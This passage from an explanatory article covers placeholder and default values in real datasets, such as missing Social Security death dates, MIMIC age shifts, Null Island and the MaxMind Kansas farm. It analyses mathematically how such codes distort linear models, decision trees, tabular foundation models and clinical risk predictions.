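The Social Security Administration and its inspector general have also documented missing dates of death, which are a different problem. The inspector general's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death in the Numident, the agency's master file of everyone with a Social Security number. About 86,000 people aged 100 or older lived in the country at the time. The auditors think most of the 18.9 million died decades ago, before electronic death reporting. About 44,000 were receiving payments, and many of those may have been alive.

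The Social Security Administration's own statements agree with the audit. Its March 2025 press release, *Social Security Addressing Aged Records*, explained that the figures in the news represented people without a date of death on record, who may not be receiving benefits. The Center for Retirement Research's *150 Year Olds Arent Getting Social Security* (2025) gives the same explanation and notes that an audit had already raised the problem in 2015. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Social Security insider describes DOGE’s rampage at the agency* (2025), former agency official Tiffany Flick said in a court declaration that the allegations about payments to very old dead people were untrue.

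So the placeholder here was probably a blank, and people misread it. The date of death is empty for people who are alive and for people whose death nobody recorded. A query that treats every blank as "alive" will return millions of impossibly old people, even if every birth date is correct.

Neither the agency nor its inspector general confirmed the 1875 explanation in these documents. Fortune (2025) wrote that the acting commissioner, Lee Dudek, "seemed to confirm" that default settings had caused the confusion, but the statement it quotes mentions only missing dates of death. There are also good reasons to doubt the explanation:

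- iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch*, a blog post, points out that ISO 8601 is a way of writing dates as text, so it has no starting point that a zero could turn into. The standard once mentioned 20 May 1875, but only to pin down the calendar. It also dates from 1988, while the agency created its main benefits file in 1962.
- The ages weren't concentrated at 150. Fox Business' *DOGE works to clean up Social Security database* reports DOGE's figures for March 2025, with 12.3 million people listed as 120 or older and about 1.3 million of them between 150 and 159. A single default date would put everyone at the same age.
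- Someone born on 20 May 1875 was still 149 when Musk spoke. The explanation works only if the query subtracted one year from another and ignored the day and month.

The best evidence comes from the agency's own data cleaning. *The 2006 Earnings Public-Use Microdata File* describes how staff prepared a 1% sample of all Social Security numbers, covering 4,413,024 people, for public release. When they plotted the years of birth, they found an abnormal spike at 1900, a year that a coding error had assigned to many people. Of the 24,843 people with that birth year, 21,269 had the same year in the Numident, 3,464 had no year there and 110 had a different one. The 3,574 false or unsupported years in the sample would correspond to about 357,000 people in the full file.

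The sample also had 13,405 records with the year of birth marked as missing, so the earnings file could represent a missing year without using a default. Another 5,935 people had birth years before 1870, which a default of 1875 would not produce.

iter.ca adds that the public version of the sample has no spike at 1875. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff had already removed some people whose recorded earnings came after age 100, and a person with a false birth year of 1875 who worked in the 1980s could have been one of them. The plot that staff made before cleaning is more convincing. It covers earnings records from 2007, though, and doesn't rule out a default in some other file.

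Missing death dates cause problems. The inspector general's auditors found that employers and individuals had used 139,211 of these old people's numbers to report about $8.5 billion in earnings for 2016 to 2020. One number appeared on 405 wage reports. The agency still declined to fill in presumed deaths, citing the cost, which it estimated at $5.5 million to $9.7 million, and the risk of recording false information.

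By May 2025 the Social Security Administration had changed course. According to NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* (2025), staff marked about 12.3 million people aged 120 or older as deceased but left some difficult cases, such as people with two or more birth dates. The auditors had accepted in 2023 that presumed deaths would put incorrect dates in the file. A cleanup like this can fill millions of blank death dates with placeholders, so anyone who uses the death records now should find out what date, if any, these people received.

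### Dates that can't be real

Mexico's open COVID-19 data has one row per patient and uses 9999-99-99, rather than an ambiguous blank, as the date of death for patients with no recorded death. Most patients survived, so the code fills most of the column. Because 9999-99-99 is not a valid date, software that tries to read it as one will stop or turn it into a null, and either result should prompt the analyst to look it up. But a rule that treats any entry in the column as a death will mark every patient as dead. The code means only that no death was on record when the ministry released the file, and some of those patients were still ill at that point.

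In MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, some patients appear to be at least 300 years old. American privacy rules treat ages above 89 as identifying, so the curators moved the birth dates of older patients to exactly 300 years before their first admission. Ages computed from these dates would badly distort an average or a model that uses age as a number, but checking the highest ages reveals the problem.

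The successor database, MIMIC-IV, gives every patient over 89 an age of 91 instead. This distorts averages far less, but it's easier to miss. A recorded age of 91 could belong to a patient of 90 or 102.

### Default coordinates and places

The point at latitude 0, longitude 0 lies in the Atlantic off West Africa. Programmers call it Null Island because records end up there when software turns empty coordinates into zeros. A range check misses these errors because both zeros are valid coordinates. A check for land animals recorded at sea will catch a misplaced beetle, but it will miss marine species such as tuna. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which combines plant and animal records from museums and observers around the world, has a warning for records at exactly this point.

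Default coordinates can also point to someone's home. MaxMind, a company that estimates where internet addresses are, gave a default location to addresses it could place only somewhere in the United States. The location was a point near the middle of the country, rounded to latitude 38, longitude −97, which was beside a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas. More than 600 million addresses were eventually assigned to it. For years, police officers and angry strangers came to the farm looking for scammers, stolen phones and missing people. After a reporter traced the cause in 2016, MaxMind moved the default to a lake.

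The coordinates were precise enough to indicate the country but far too imprecise to identify a house. A single point doesn't show how precise it is, so the file needs another column for precision. Without one, a fraud model that compares a customer's location with their billing address would treat the farm as the customer's actual location.

Lists of places and other options have defaults too. Besides the many people apparently born in Alabama, Belen and Taskaya Temizel give the example of a form with "female" preselected under gender, which records a man as a woman if he skips the question. This is harder to detect than a default birthday because it doesn't create an obvious spike, since about half of the entries should be "female" anyway.

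### Names, masks and filler text

Some people have only one name, but most forms require two. On US visas, officials enter FNU, for "first name unknown", when a passport doesn't give a first name separately. Other organizations then copy FNU as a first name. This recreates the voter-file problem, because two unrelated people with the same surname now match on both names if each is recorded as FNU.

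De-identification puts placeholders into text. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, replaces people's names with masks such as NAME_1. The clinical notes that accompany MIMIC-IV use three underscores for any detail that could identify a patient. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and in these files the correct continuation of "My name is" may well be NAME_1, so a model trained on enough of this text can write the mask in its own answers. In a clinical note, the same three underscores can hide a name, a date or a hospital, so the model may also learn to leave a gap where a doctor needs a date.

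*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) measures a related effect by comparing how five models perform on several benchmarks with real names in the questions and with pseudonyms in their place. The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all five did as well or better with pseudonyms, perhaps because the changed names no longer prompt the familiar false answers. These results don't show how often a model trained on masked text reproduces the masks.

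One of its results looks like a placeholder itself. The model Teuken-7B scores 0.00 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, with or without pseudonyms, though random guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right. The scoring program probably couldn't parse the model's answers and counted them all as wrong, in which case the 0.00 stands for a missing measurement.

Designers use "lorem ipsum", a scrambled Latin passage, to fill a page before the real text is ready. In 2014 Google Translate turned "lorem ipsum" into "China", and "Lorem Ipsum" with capitals into "NATO". The likely cause was its training data. Translation systems at the time learned from pages published in two languages, and if one version still contained filler, the system would match the Latin with the real text in the other.

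Image collections have a similar fault. Many large ones distribute web addresses and captions rather than the pictures, so each user has to download the images. When somebody deletes a photo, the website may send a placeholder picture reading "image unavailable" instead of an error. The download succeeds, and the placeholder is paired with the deleted photo's caption. If this happens to a thousand photos, the model is trained on the same placeholder with a thousand different captions. The number of placeholders depends on the download date, so two teams using the same list of addresses can end up with different training data.

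### Values to search for

| Type of column | Search for |
|---|---|
| Any date | 1 January 1970; 31 December 1969; 30 or 31 December 1899; 1 January 1900; 9999-12-31; 9999-99-99 |
| Date of birth | 1 January; the first of every month; 15 June; any birthday that is unusually common in one state or hospital; a spike at 1900; ages over 115 |
| Age | The highest value, especially if many people share it; 91 and 300 in hospital data |
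| Date of death, or any end date | Blanks that could mean either "still going" or "nobody recorded it" |
| Coordinates | 0, 0; whole-number pairs such as 38, −97; the center of a country or state; any point with far more records than its neighbors |
| Place name or category | The first item in the list; the option already selected on the form; "Unknown" and "Other" |
| Personal name | FNU; LNU ("last name unknown"); "Unknown"; "Test"; "name"; NAME_1 |
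| Free text | "lorem ipsum"; three underscores; NAME_1 and similar masks; "N/A"; sentences that recur word for word |
| Images | Identical files with different captions; pictures that contain the words "unavailable" or "no longer available" |

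## What a model learns from a placeholder

The damage from a placeholder depends on the kind of model as well as the value. One -999 in 11,000 rows can halve a column's estimated effect in a linear regression but would hardly change a decision tree trained on the same rows.

### Linear regression

Suppose an outcome *y* equals *a* + *bx* plus noise, where the feature *x* has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and a constant *c* replaces a randomly chosen share *p* of the *x* values. The fitted slope is the covariance of the recorded column with *y* divided by the variance of the recorded column, so any error the placeholder causes in the slope comes from changes in these two quantities.

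- The covariance falls from *bs*² to (1 − *p*)*bs*², because only the remaining real values still vary with *y*.
- The variance becomes (1 − *p*)*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(*m* − *c*)². The first part is the spread of the real values, and the second comes from the gap between them and the placeholder.

The factor 1 − *p* cancels, which leaves

fitted slope = *b* · *s*² / (*s*² + *p*(*m* − *c*)²).

In a column with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, replacing 5% of the values with 0 multiplies the slope by 100 / (100 + 0.05 · 50²) = 100/225, which leaves 44% of it. Replacing 1% with -999 multiplies the slope by 100 / (100 + 0.01 · 1,049²), which leaves under 1%. The -999 does far more harm despite being rarer because the formula squares the placeholder's distance from the mean but not the share of values replaced.

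| Placeholder | Slope left if 1% of rows have it | Slope left if 5% have it | Share that halves the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the mean) | 100% | 100% | None |
| 0 | 80% | 44% | 1 row in 25 |
| -999 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1 row in 11,000 |
| 9999 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 1 row in 990,000 |

The placeholder makes predictions wrong for everybody, including people whose values are correct. With 5% zeros, someone with a real value of 60 gets a prediction 5.6*b* above the average, when it should be 10*b* above. Someone whose value is missing gets a prediction 21*b* below the average, when it should be roughly average because the gaps are random.

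The test score does fall in this case. The column now explains only 42% as much of the variation in *y* as it did before. But a developer who has never seen the clean column has nothing to compare this with, and will probably conclude that the column was always a weak predictor. If the table has a related column, such as waist size next to a damaged weight column, the regression attributes part of the effect to the related column, which hides the problem further.

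### Decision trees

A decision tree predicts through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below 110. To choose a question, the training program sorts the column, tries a cut-off in each gap between neighboring values and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. Only the order of the values matters, so in a column of weights, a placeholder of -1 has the same effect as one of -999.

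A decision tree can isolate a placeholder outside the real range with a single cut-off. Suppose that 30% of the patients behind the clinic's 1,200 zeros among 10,000 blood pressures, mostly emergencies, later need intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. If the lowest real reading is 70, a cut-off at 35 separates exactly the 1,200 patients without a reading, and the tree now contains the rule "below 35, the risk is 30%". A doctor who checks the rule may well approve it because very low blood pressure is dangerous, even though no patient in the table had a real reading that low.

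Whether the tree makes this split depends on how much the split improves its predictions. A common measure is the drop in Gini impurity, 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of a group that has the outcome. If placeholders make up a share *p* of the records, separating them from the rest lowers the impurity by 2*p*(1 − *p*)Δ², where Δ is the difference in risk between the two groups. Here that is 2 · 0.12 · 0.88 · 0.2², or about 0.008. If nurses had skipped readings at random, Δ would be close to 0 and the split would gain almost nothing. The zeros would then usually stay grouped with the genuinely low readings and make the prediction for those patients less accurate.

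Isolating a placeholder that falls within the range of real values takes two cut-offs, one on each side. The isolated group will also include the real entries with the same value.

Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, tested several model families with random, out-of-range codes. Their regression results only partly match the reasoning above. All five methods lost a lot of accuracy, and random forests, which average many trees, held up best. But single decision trees mostly did worse than linear regression, likely because the codes were just outside each column's range, such as -1 for age. The paper points out that -1000 might give different results, and by the slope formula it would have hurt the linear models far more.

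Classification suffered much less. When only the training rows contained placeholders, replacing less than 40% of the values made no significant difference, although Budach and colleagues had expected the classifiers to become biased toward the placeholders. The exception was a support vector machine, a model that separates classes with a boundary. Its performance on one table dropped sharply once more than half of the values were placeholders.

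Three quarters of the features in the three classification tables were categorical, which may explain part of this resilience. The standard preparation gives each category its own yes/no column, so the word "empty" gets a column that marks where values are missing. A table of laboratory values lacks this protection because its columns are numeric.

### Rescaled columns and distances between rows

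Many programs standardize each column before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes no difference to ordinary linear regression or to trees, but neural networks depend on it, and a placeholder distorts both numbers. In the column where 1% of the values are -999, the mean drops from 50 to 39.5 and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 105. After standardizing, real values of 40 and 60 are 0.19 units apart instead of 2. To treat the two differently, a neural network needs weights about ten times as large, and common training methods penalize large weights.

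Scaling every column to run from 0 to 1 has the same problem. If the real values lie between 20 and 80, the -999 becomes 0 and all the real values fall between 0.94 and 1.

Placeholders cause an extra problem for methods that compare rows by distance. A nearest-neighbor model predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar patients in the training data, where similarity usually means a small sum of squared differences across the columns. Two patients with a weight of -999 differ by 0 kg, while a patient coded -999 and one of 74 kg differ by 1,073 kg. Even after standardizing, the code in the example column lies about 10 standard deviations from the real values, while two random rows in an undamaged column differ by about 1.1. So unless the table has dozens of other columns, the nearest neighbors of an unweighed patient will mostly be other unweighed patients, whatever their age or illness.

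Clustering, which groups rows without using labels, fails for the same reason. Budach and colleagues tested it on a table with 16 measurements for each of thousands of images of capital letters. After they replaced 10% of the entries with placeholder codes, a method that looks for dense regions found one cluster instead of 26. On a table of forest plots with the same share of entries replaced, the score of a method that repeatedly merges similar rows fell almost to zero. The researchers think the methods grouped rows by shared codes.

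### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models now lead most rankings for prediction on tables. Developers pretrain them on many tables, often artificial ones. An analyst then gives the model the labeled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and the model returns predictions without further training.

*TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the approach, reported poor results on tables with many missing values and explained that its developers had not focused on them. Current models mark missing cells. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) encodes each cell together with an indicator for missing values. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* adds a learned signal to each missing cell, and between 21% and 27% of its artificial training tables contain gaps. A 0 entered in place of a missing value receives neither the indicator nor the learned signal.

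Several recent studies test how these models cope with imperfect data, but none of them tests unmarked codes:

- Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN artificial tables with up to 512 columns, most of them irrelevant, and with up to 35% wrong labels. They found it very robust. They list missing values among the usual flaws of real tables but didn't test them.
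- *Data Language Models* (2026) describes a test that deletes up to 70% of the values at random from the rows to predict. The new model it presents receives these gaps as missing.
- Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, ran 11 of these models on up to 241 datasets to see whether their stated probabilities and ranges could be trusted. Their measures don't isolate the effect of placeholders.

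The real tables in such benchmarks probably contain some unmarked codes, given how often Qahtan and colleagues found them in public data. A good average score therefore suggests the codes aren't catastrophic, but it doesn't show how much they reduce accuracy or what the models learned from them.

Some researchers have created unmarked placeholder codes while preparing a benchmark. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) describes replacing missing numbers with 0 and missing categories with -1 before giving the tables to TabPFN v2.5. Running the same tables with and without this step would have come close to the missing experiment.

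The design of TabPFN-3.5 hints at how placeholders are likely to affect it. The model uses each value's rank within its column alongside the value itself, which undoes much of the squeezing that an extreme code such as -999 causes. If -999 makes up 1% of a column, the real values still spread over 99% of the rank scale. But the ranks don't distinguish a missing value from a real one. In the Pima diabetes table, where nearly half of the insulin values are 0, the zeros would share a rank of about 0.24 and the real measurements would fill the upper half of the scale, so the input would represent unmeasured insulin as low insulin.

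Older versions seem more exposed. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost 8 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when an experiment erased the distances between values, compared with 4.3 points for an ordinary neural network. A placeholder code far from the real values shrinks those distances but doesn't erase them. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) also cites evidence that data errors can distort TabPFN's results for both clean and corrupted rows. This is expected because the model bases every prediction on the same labeled rows.

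Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, propose a way to tell such a model how far to trust each cell. For each cell, the model receives α · e(*v*) + (1 − α) · *b*, where e(*v*) represents the recorded value, *b* represents "not observed" and α is the confidence in the value, from 0 (the value has no influence) to 1. They also give "not applicable" its own representation, for cases such as the time since the last contact with a customer the company has never contacted. Both would help with the credit codes described earlier, but somebody has to identify the codes first, because an unmarked 0 enters the formula as an ordinary observation with α = 1.

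### The pneumonia patients without a heart rate

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found the clearest example of a spurious rule from a placeholder. They trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, on data that Gregory Cooper and colleagues had used in a 2005 paper. The model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

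log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve built from many small decision trees. Anyone can plot the curve and see how much each value of a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The curve for heart rate looked like this:

| Recorded heart rate | Patients in the data | Contribution to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% of all patients | −0.04, the lowest on the curve |
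| 10 to 30 | A few, with a dangerously slow pulse | Raised |
| 38 to 125 | None | +0.22 |
| 125 to 200 | Some, with a fast pulse | Raised |

A heart rate of 0 was the code for a missing value. The model associated it with the lowest risk, and a normal pulse with higher risk. Hospital staff often skip a measurement when the patient seems normal, or record only abnormal results. The data fit this pattern well, because most heart rates in any real group of patients would fall between 38 and 125, and none of the recorded ones did. So a 0 nearly always meant a normal pulse, and the model correctly learned that these patients were at low risk.

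The model's error is between 38 and 125. No patients had a recorded pulse in that range, so the model filled the gap from the patients on either side, who were sicker. The contributions average zero over all patients, so those of the 9% with a recorded pulse must average about +0.4. A patient with a recorded pulse of 80 therefore gets odds of death about 30% higher than the same patient with no pulse on record, since the log-odds differ by 0.26 and e^0.26 is 1.30.

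Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make a similar mistake, because most models interpolate where they have no data. A Bayesian model with a strong prior assumption of ordinary risk might avoid it. A random test set wouldn't reveal the error, because it has the same gap in its data. The error does harm only once somebody enters normal heart rates.

Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem, including Rich Caruana, who co-wrote both the 2005 and 2023 papers, so even people who know a dataset well can miss such a fault. Plotting the curve made the fault visible, and Chen and colleagues could then correct that part of the curve by hand.

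The same paper describes a second case in which the placeholder lay inside the real range. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. It was missing for 60% of the patients in an intensive-care table, often because a quick look at the patient's fingertip had already shown good circulation. Somebody had filled these gaps with the mean of the other patients, 323.6. Healthy values are around 1,000, so many fairly healthy patients were given a value typical of poor lungs, and the model's risk curve dips sharply at 323.

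Here the placeholder puts real patients at risk straight away. Someone with a measured ratio of 323 gets a low-risk prediction because many healthy people have the same number as a placeholder. The dip barely affects overall accuracy, since the prediction is right for the 60%. Editing the curve can't help, because the two groups need different predictions at the same value. A 0 would have been a better placeholder in this column, as it would at least have kept the groups separate.

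### Codes that carry information

The slope formula assumes that placeholders fall at random, in which case they carry no information about the outcome and only add noise. But in both of Chen and colleagues' cases, the placeholder code was a sign of health. This is informative missingness, where a value's absence helps predict the outcome.

For linear regression, the difference takes one extra term. Let Δ be the average outcome of the rows with the placeholder minus the average outcome of the others, and let *m* and *s* describe the real values that remain. Then

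fitted slope = (*bs*² − *p*(*m* − *c*)Δ) / (*s*² + *p*(*m* − *c*)²).

If the gaps are random, Δ is 0 and the slope only shrinks, but if they are informative, the slope can change sign. Suppose a feature has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and a fifth of its values are replaced with 0. The slope reaches zero when Δ is 10*b*, the change in outcome associated with one standard deviation of the real feature. If the patients with a 0 are sicker than the others by more than this amount, the model learns that high values are protective when they are harmful. This can happen with the zero cholesterol values in the heart disease data.

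Missing values are often informative in medicine because doctors order tests for a reason. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of models to predict which measurements were missing from the intensive-care table. For seven of the nine incomplete columns, these models had an AUC above 0.84. Urea was more likely to be missing when the patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors saw less need for a blood test. Sodium was usually missing when bilirubin was, because of how blood tests are grouped. The larger standard panel includes both, so any patient with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result.

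An absent entry can also have two causes with opposite implications. *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* (Han, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis that doesn't appear in a patient's record. Perhaps nobody has diagnosed the condition, or another provider did but never shared the diagnosis. A table with one yes/no column per disease stores a 0 in both cases, so a model learns an average of the two.

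Anyone who knows the code can check whether it is informative. Chen and colleagues give missing values a number of their own, train the model and look at the contribution it assigns to that number. If the gaps are completely random, the contribution should be close to zero, which they check by dividing it by its standard error. On artificial gaps that depended on other columns, this method detected 88.5% to 91% of cases. Little's test, the usual statistical check, detected all of them, with false alarms in 3.5% to 7% of the random cases. The older test is therefore the better detector here, but the plotted contribution also shows whether the code raises or lowers the predicted risk.

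It is much harder to separate what a test result contributes from what the decision to order the test contributes. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, use lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, as their example. Two patients have results of 4.2 and 1.1, and two others have a -1 because nobody ordered the test. The column now also records the doctor's decision, since the test took place exactly when the value isn't -1. In terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the column's information about the outcome *Y* splits into two parts:

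*I*(column; *Y*) = *I*(ordered; *Y*) + P(ordered) · *I*(result; *Y* | ordered).

Whether a patient was given a test can be a strong predictor by itself. Shahin and colleagues cite earlier research in which, for most common laboratory tests, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival without the result. If a chart ranks "lactate" as an important feature, that ranking may therefore mostly reflect who got the test.

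The two sides of this split overlap. Doctors order lactate tests for patients who seem ill, so the order is partly a clue to the lactate level itself. Shahin and colleagues prove that when ordering depends on the level, the distribution of lactate among untested patients can't be recovered from the data. Without that distribution, no analysis of the table can determine how much of the prediction comes from the patients' bodies and how much from the hospital's habits.

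When a test is rarely ordered, a model can learn almost nothing from its column except whether the test was ordered. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes the records of 707 patients in which three specialized laboratory measures were each missing for more than 99%. At most seven patients had a result for any one of them, too few for a model to learn what a high or low value means. The clinics measured blood pressure routinely and recorded it for all 707 patients, so a model trained on that column learns only from the readings.

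## When a placeholder is harmless and when it fails in use

There is a good argument for leaving placeholder codes alone when values go missing in the same way in training and in use. A column with -999 in every gap is the same as one an analyst has filled with a constant. Several theorems show that, under this condition, a flexible enough model can still reach the best possible predictions from such a column, even if nobody tells it what the code means. But the way values go missing often changes between training and use, and then the theorems no longer apply.

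### Why a constant can be enough

The best possible prediction for a row is the average outcome of all rows that look like it, with gaps counting as part of the look. For a 60-year-old without a blood pressure reading, it is the average outcome of 60-year-olds without a reading. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, proved that a model can still reach this target after someone fills the gaps with a constant. Suppose that only the column x₁ has gaps and that a constant *c* fills all of them. With unlimited data, a flexible model's predictions approach

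- the average outcome of rows with a gap and the same values in the other columns, if x₁ = *c*;
- the average outcome of rows with the same recorded values, if x₁ is anything else.

The constant is just a name for "missing", so 0 and -999 work equally well.

This proof required the gaps to depend only on the other columns. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, removed that restriction. Their theorem covers all three missingness mechanisms, any number of incomplete columns and almost every rule for filling gaps. Statisticians usually advise against filling gaps with a constant because it distorts correlations, which a predictive model doesn't need to preserve. Contrary to the usual advice, Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, recommend making filled values conspicuous rather than plausible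 when the goal is prediction.

In plain terms, a constant code does no harm if

- there is enough data, and the model is flexible enough to treat the code differently from the numbers around it;
- the code is recognizable, meaning that real entries practically never have the same value;
- values go missing in use as they did in training, and the same code replaces them.

A model can need a lot of data to handle placeholders well. Ten incomplete columns allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of missing values, and each combination has its own best prediction rule. Le Morvan and colleagues warn that the function to be learned may jump at the filled values and take a very large number of rows to approximate. More rows don't solve the problem for linear regression, because it has to use the same slope for placeholder codes and real measurements.

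### When real entries share the code

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out what happens if some real entries equal the code. Among rows that agree in all other columns, let η be the share with a gap and *p* the share with a real value of *c*. For every row that contains *c*, the model's prediction approaches

α · (average outcome of rows with a gap) + (1 − α) · (average outcome of rows with a real *c*), where α = η / (η + *p*).

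α is the probability that a recorded *c* stands for a missing value. For a blood pressure of 0, α is 1 because no living patient has that reading. The prediction is then the right one for patients whose reading is missing.

Suppose that in a column counting earlier hospital stays, 12% of patients have a 0 because their history is unknown, and 48% have a 0 because this is their first stay. The fraction of zeros that are placeholders, α, is then 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. If 30% of patients with an unknown history need intensive care, compared with 5% of first-time patients, the model predicts 0.2 · 30% + 0.8 · 5% = 10% for both groups. This is too low for patients with an unknown history and too high for first-time patients, and adding more rows would not correct it.

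The same formula implies a penalty for filling a category column with its most common entry. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this approach on 41 datasets. With artificially generated outcomes, accuracy was on average 0.03 to 0.06 lower than when missing values had their own category. With the real outcomes, available for 35 of the datasets, they found no significant difference. Other imperfections in a real table can evidently mask the theoretical penalty.

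In theory, even the mean of a continuous column is a safe placeholder, because a real value almost never equals it exactly. In practice, a model groups neighboring values together, so it can still treat the placeholder and nearby real values alike, as happened with the P/F ratios near 323.6.

### How little better estimates gain

If filling missing values with a constant can be enough, using a careful estimate instead shouldn't improve predictions much. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested this on 19 datasets in *Imputation for prediction*. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random and filled the gaps with four methods, from the column mean to random forests. They compared the accuracy of the filled values with the accuracy of the final predictions, using R², the share of variation explained.

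Raising the R² of the filled values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees, the gain was about a quarter of that. When 50% of values were missing, using the best method instead of the column mean raised the R² of the filled values by about 0.3, but raised the R² of XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075.

Random deletion is the easiest case for sophisticated imputation methods. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made high values more likely to go missing, filling the gaps with more accurate estimates made XGBoost slightly worse on average, unless it also had a missingness indicator. This is probably because XGBoost can still detect which values were missing when the same mean fills every gap, but good estimates are hard to distinguish from real data.

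The indicator usually helped even when values were missing purely by chance, so that the gaps carried no information about the outcome. To find out why, Le Morvan and Varoquaux shuffled each row's indicator values across columns, which preserved the number of gaps but not their location, and the benefit disappeared. They suspect that the indicator lets the model treat a filled value differently from an identical real one.

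In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) also found that the accuracy of filled values correlated only weakly with the accuracy of predictions (rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.32). These findings support leaving a recognizable code in place, as long as nothing changes after training.

### When the gaps change after training

A model can learn what a placeholder means only if the placeholder appears in its training data. Josse and colleagues give an example in which *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the outcome is x² plus noise. If a model is trained only on complete rows and gaps are later filled with the mean, 0.5, it predicts 0.5² = 0.25 for the filled rows, but their average outcome is 1/3. A similar error occurs if the placeholder changes after training. If the training rows have 128 in every gap and new software fills gaps with 131, the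 model treats each 131 as a measurement.

The share of missing values can also change between training and use. Salvador and colleagues deleted 10% or 30% of the values from the training rows of 36 datasets and a different share, up to 70%, from the test rows. With standard ways of filling gaps, including the mean, accuracy fell to about 70% of its level on complete data. Some of that loss is unavoidable because rows with more gaps contain less information. But some came from the filling, since a method that learned to fill gaps and predict at the same time kept 82% of the accuracy. This method had no advantage when the share of gaps rose only from 10% to 30%, which suggests that small changes are less of a problem.

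### The vaccination records

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) give the clearest analysis of such changes in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the others tested had probably had their shots at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider had no record of them.

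A missing vaccination record looks the same as a true "no". If the tested patients were typical of the region and every recorded "yes" was correct, between 59% and 84% of the patients without a vaccination record had been vaccinated. This percentage is α in the earlier formula, and it depends on how the hospital collects its records.

Suppose that 80% of the patients are vaccinated, and that a complication affects 2% of vaccinated and 10% of unvaccinated patients. About two thirds of the apparent "no" group are then vaccinated, so a model trained on these records learns a risk of 4.7% for a "no". Later, the hospital adds a question about vaccination to its intake form, and everyone answers it correctly. The records are now more accurate and the patients' health hasn't changed, but the model still predicts 4.7% for a "no", which now means unvaccinated and carries a risk of 10%.

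### What the theorems say about an indicator

Zhou and colleagues describe this situation with a simple model. Each person has true values *x* and an outcome *y*. The table contains x̃ⱼ = xⱼ · ξⱼ, where ξⱼ is 1 if the value of column *j* reached the table and 0 if it didn't. In their main case, each value of column *j* has the same chance mⱼ of being replaced by 0, independently of everything else. A missingness shift changes these chances while the population stays the same.

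If the table also has indicators, which reveal every ξ, the best predictor need not change, because a recorded "no" and an absent answer are then different inputs and the average outcome for each stays the same however common the gaps become. The proof covers gaps that occur by chance or depend only on fully recorded columns. The model must also have seen the relevant combinations of gaps in training.

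Without indicators, the meaning of a 0 changes with the rate of missing values, so the best predictor changes too, and the old one can become useless. In Zhou and colleagues' first example, two columns carry the same signal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is that signal plus noise. In the training records, column 1 is missing 90% of the time and column 2 only 10%. In use, the rates swap, perhaps because the hospital changed laboratory systems.

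The table below shows the best linear model for each period and its mean squared error, leaving out the noise that no model can predict:

| Predictor | Weight on column 1 | Weight on column 2 | Error on training records | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training records | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Best for the records in use | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Always guess the mean | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

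After the swap, 81% of rows have a value only in column 1. The old model multiplies that value by 0.11, so its prediction for these rows is about a ninth of what it should be. If the missing rates are 99% and 1%, the old model's error in use rises to 0.97, almost the same as the error from guessing the mean.

A more flexible model could avoid the problem here. The signal is almost never exactly 0, so a 0 can be recognized as a missing value, and the model could use whichever column isn't 0. That rule has an error of 0.09 in both periods, all of it from rows where both values are missing.

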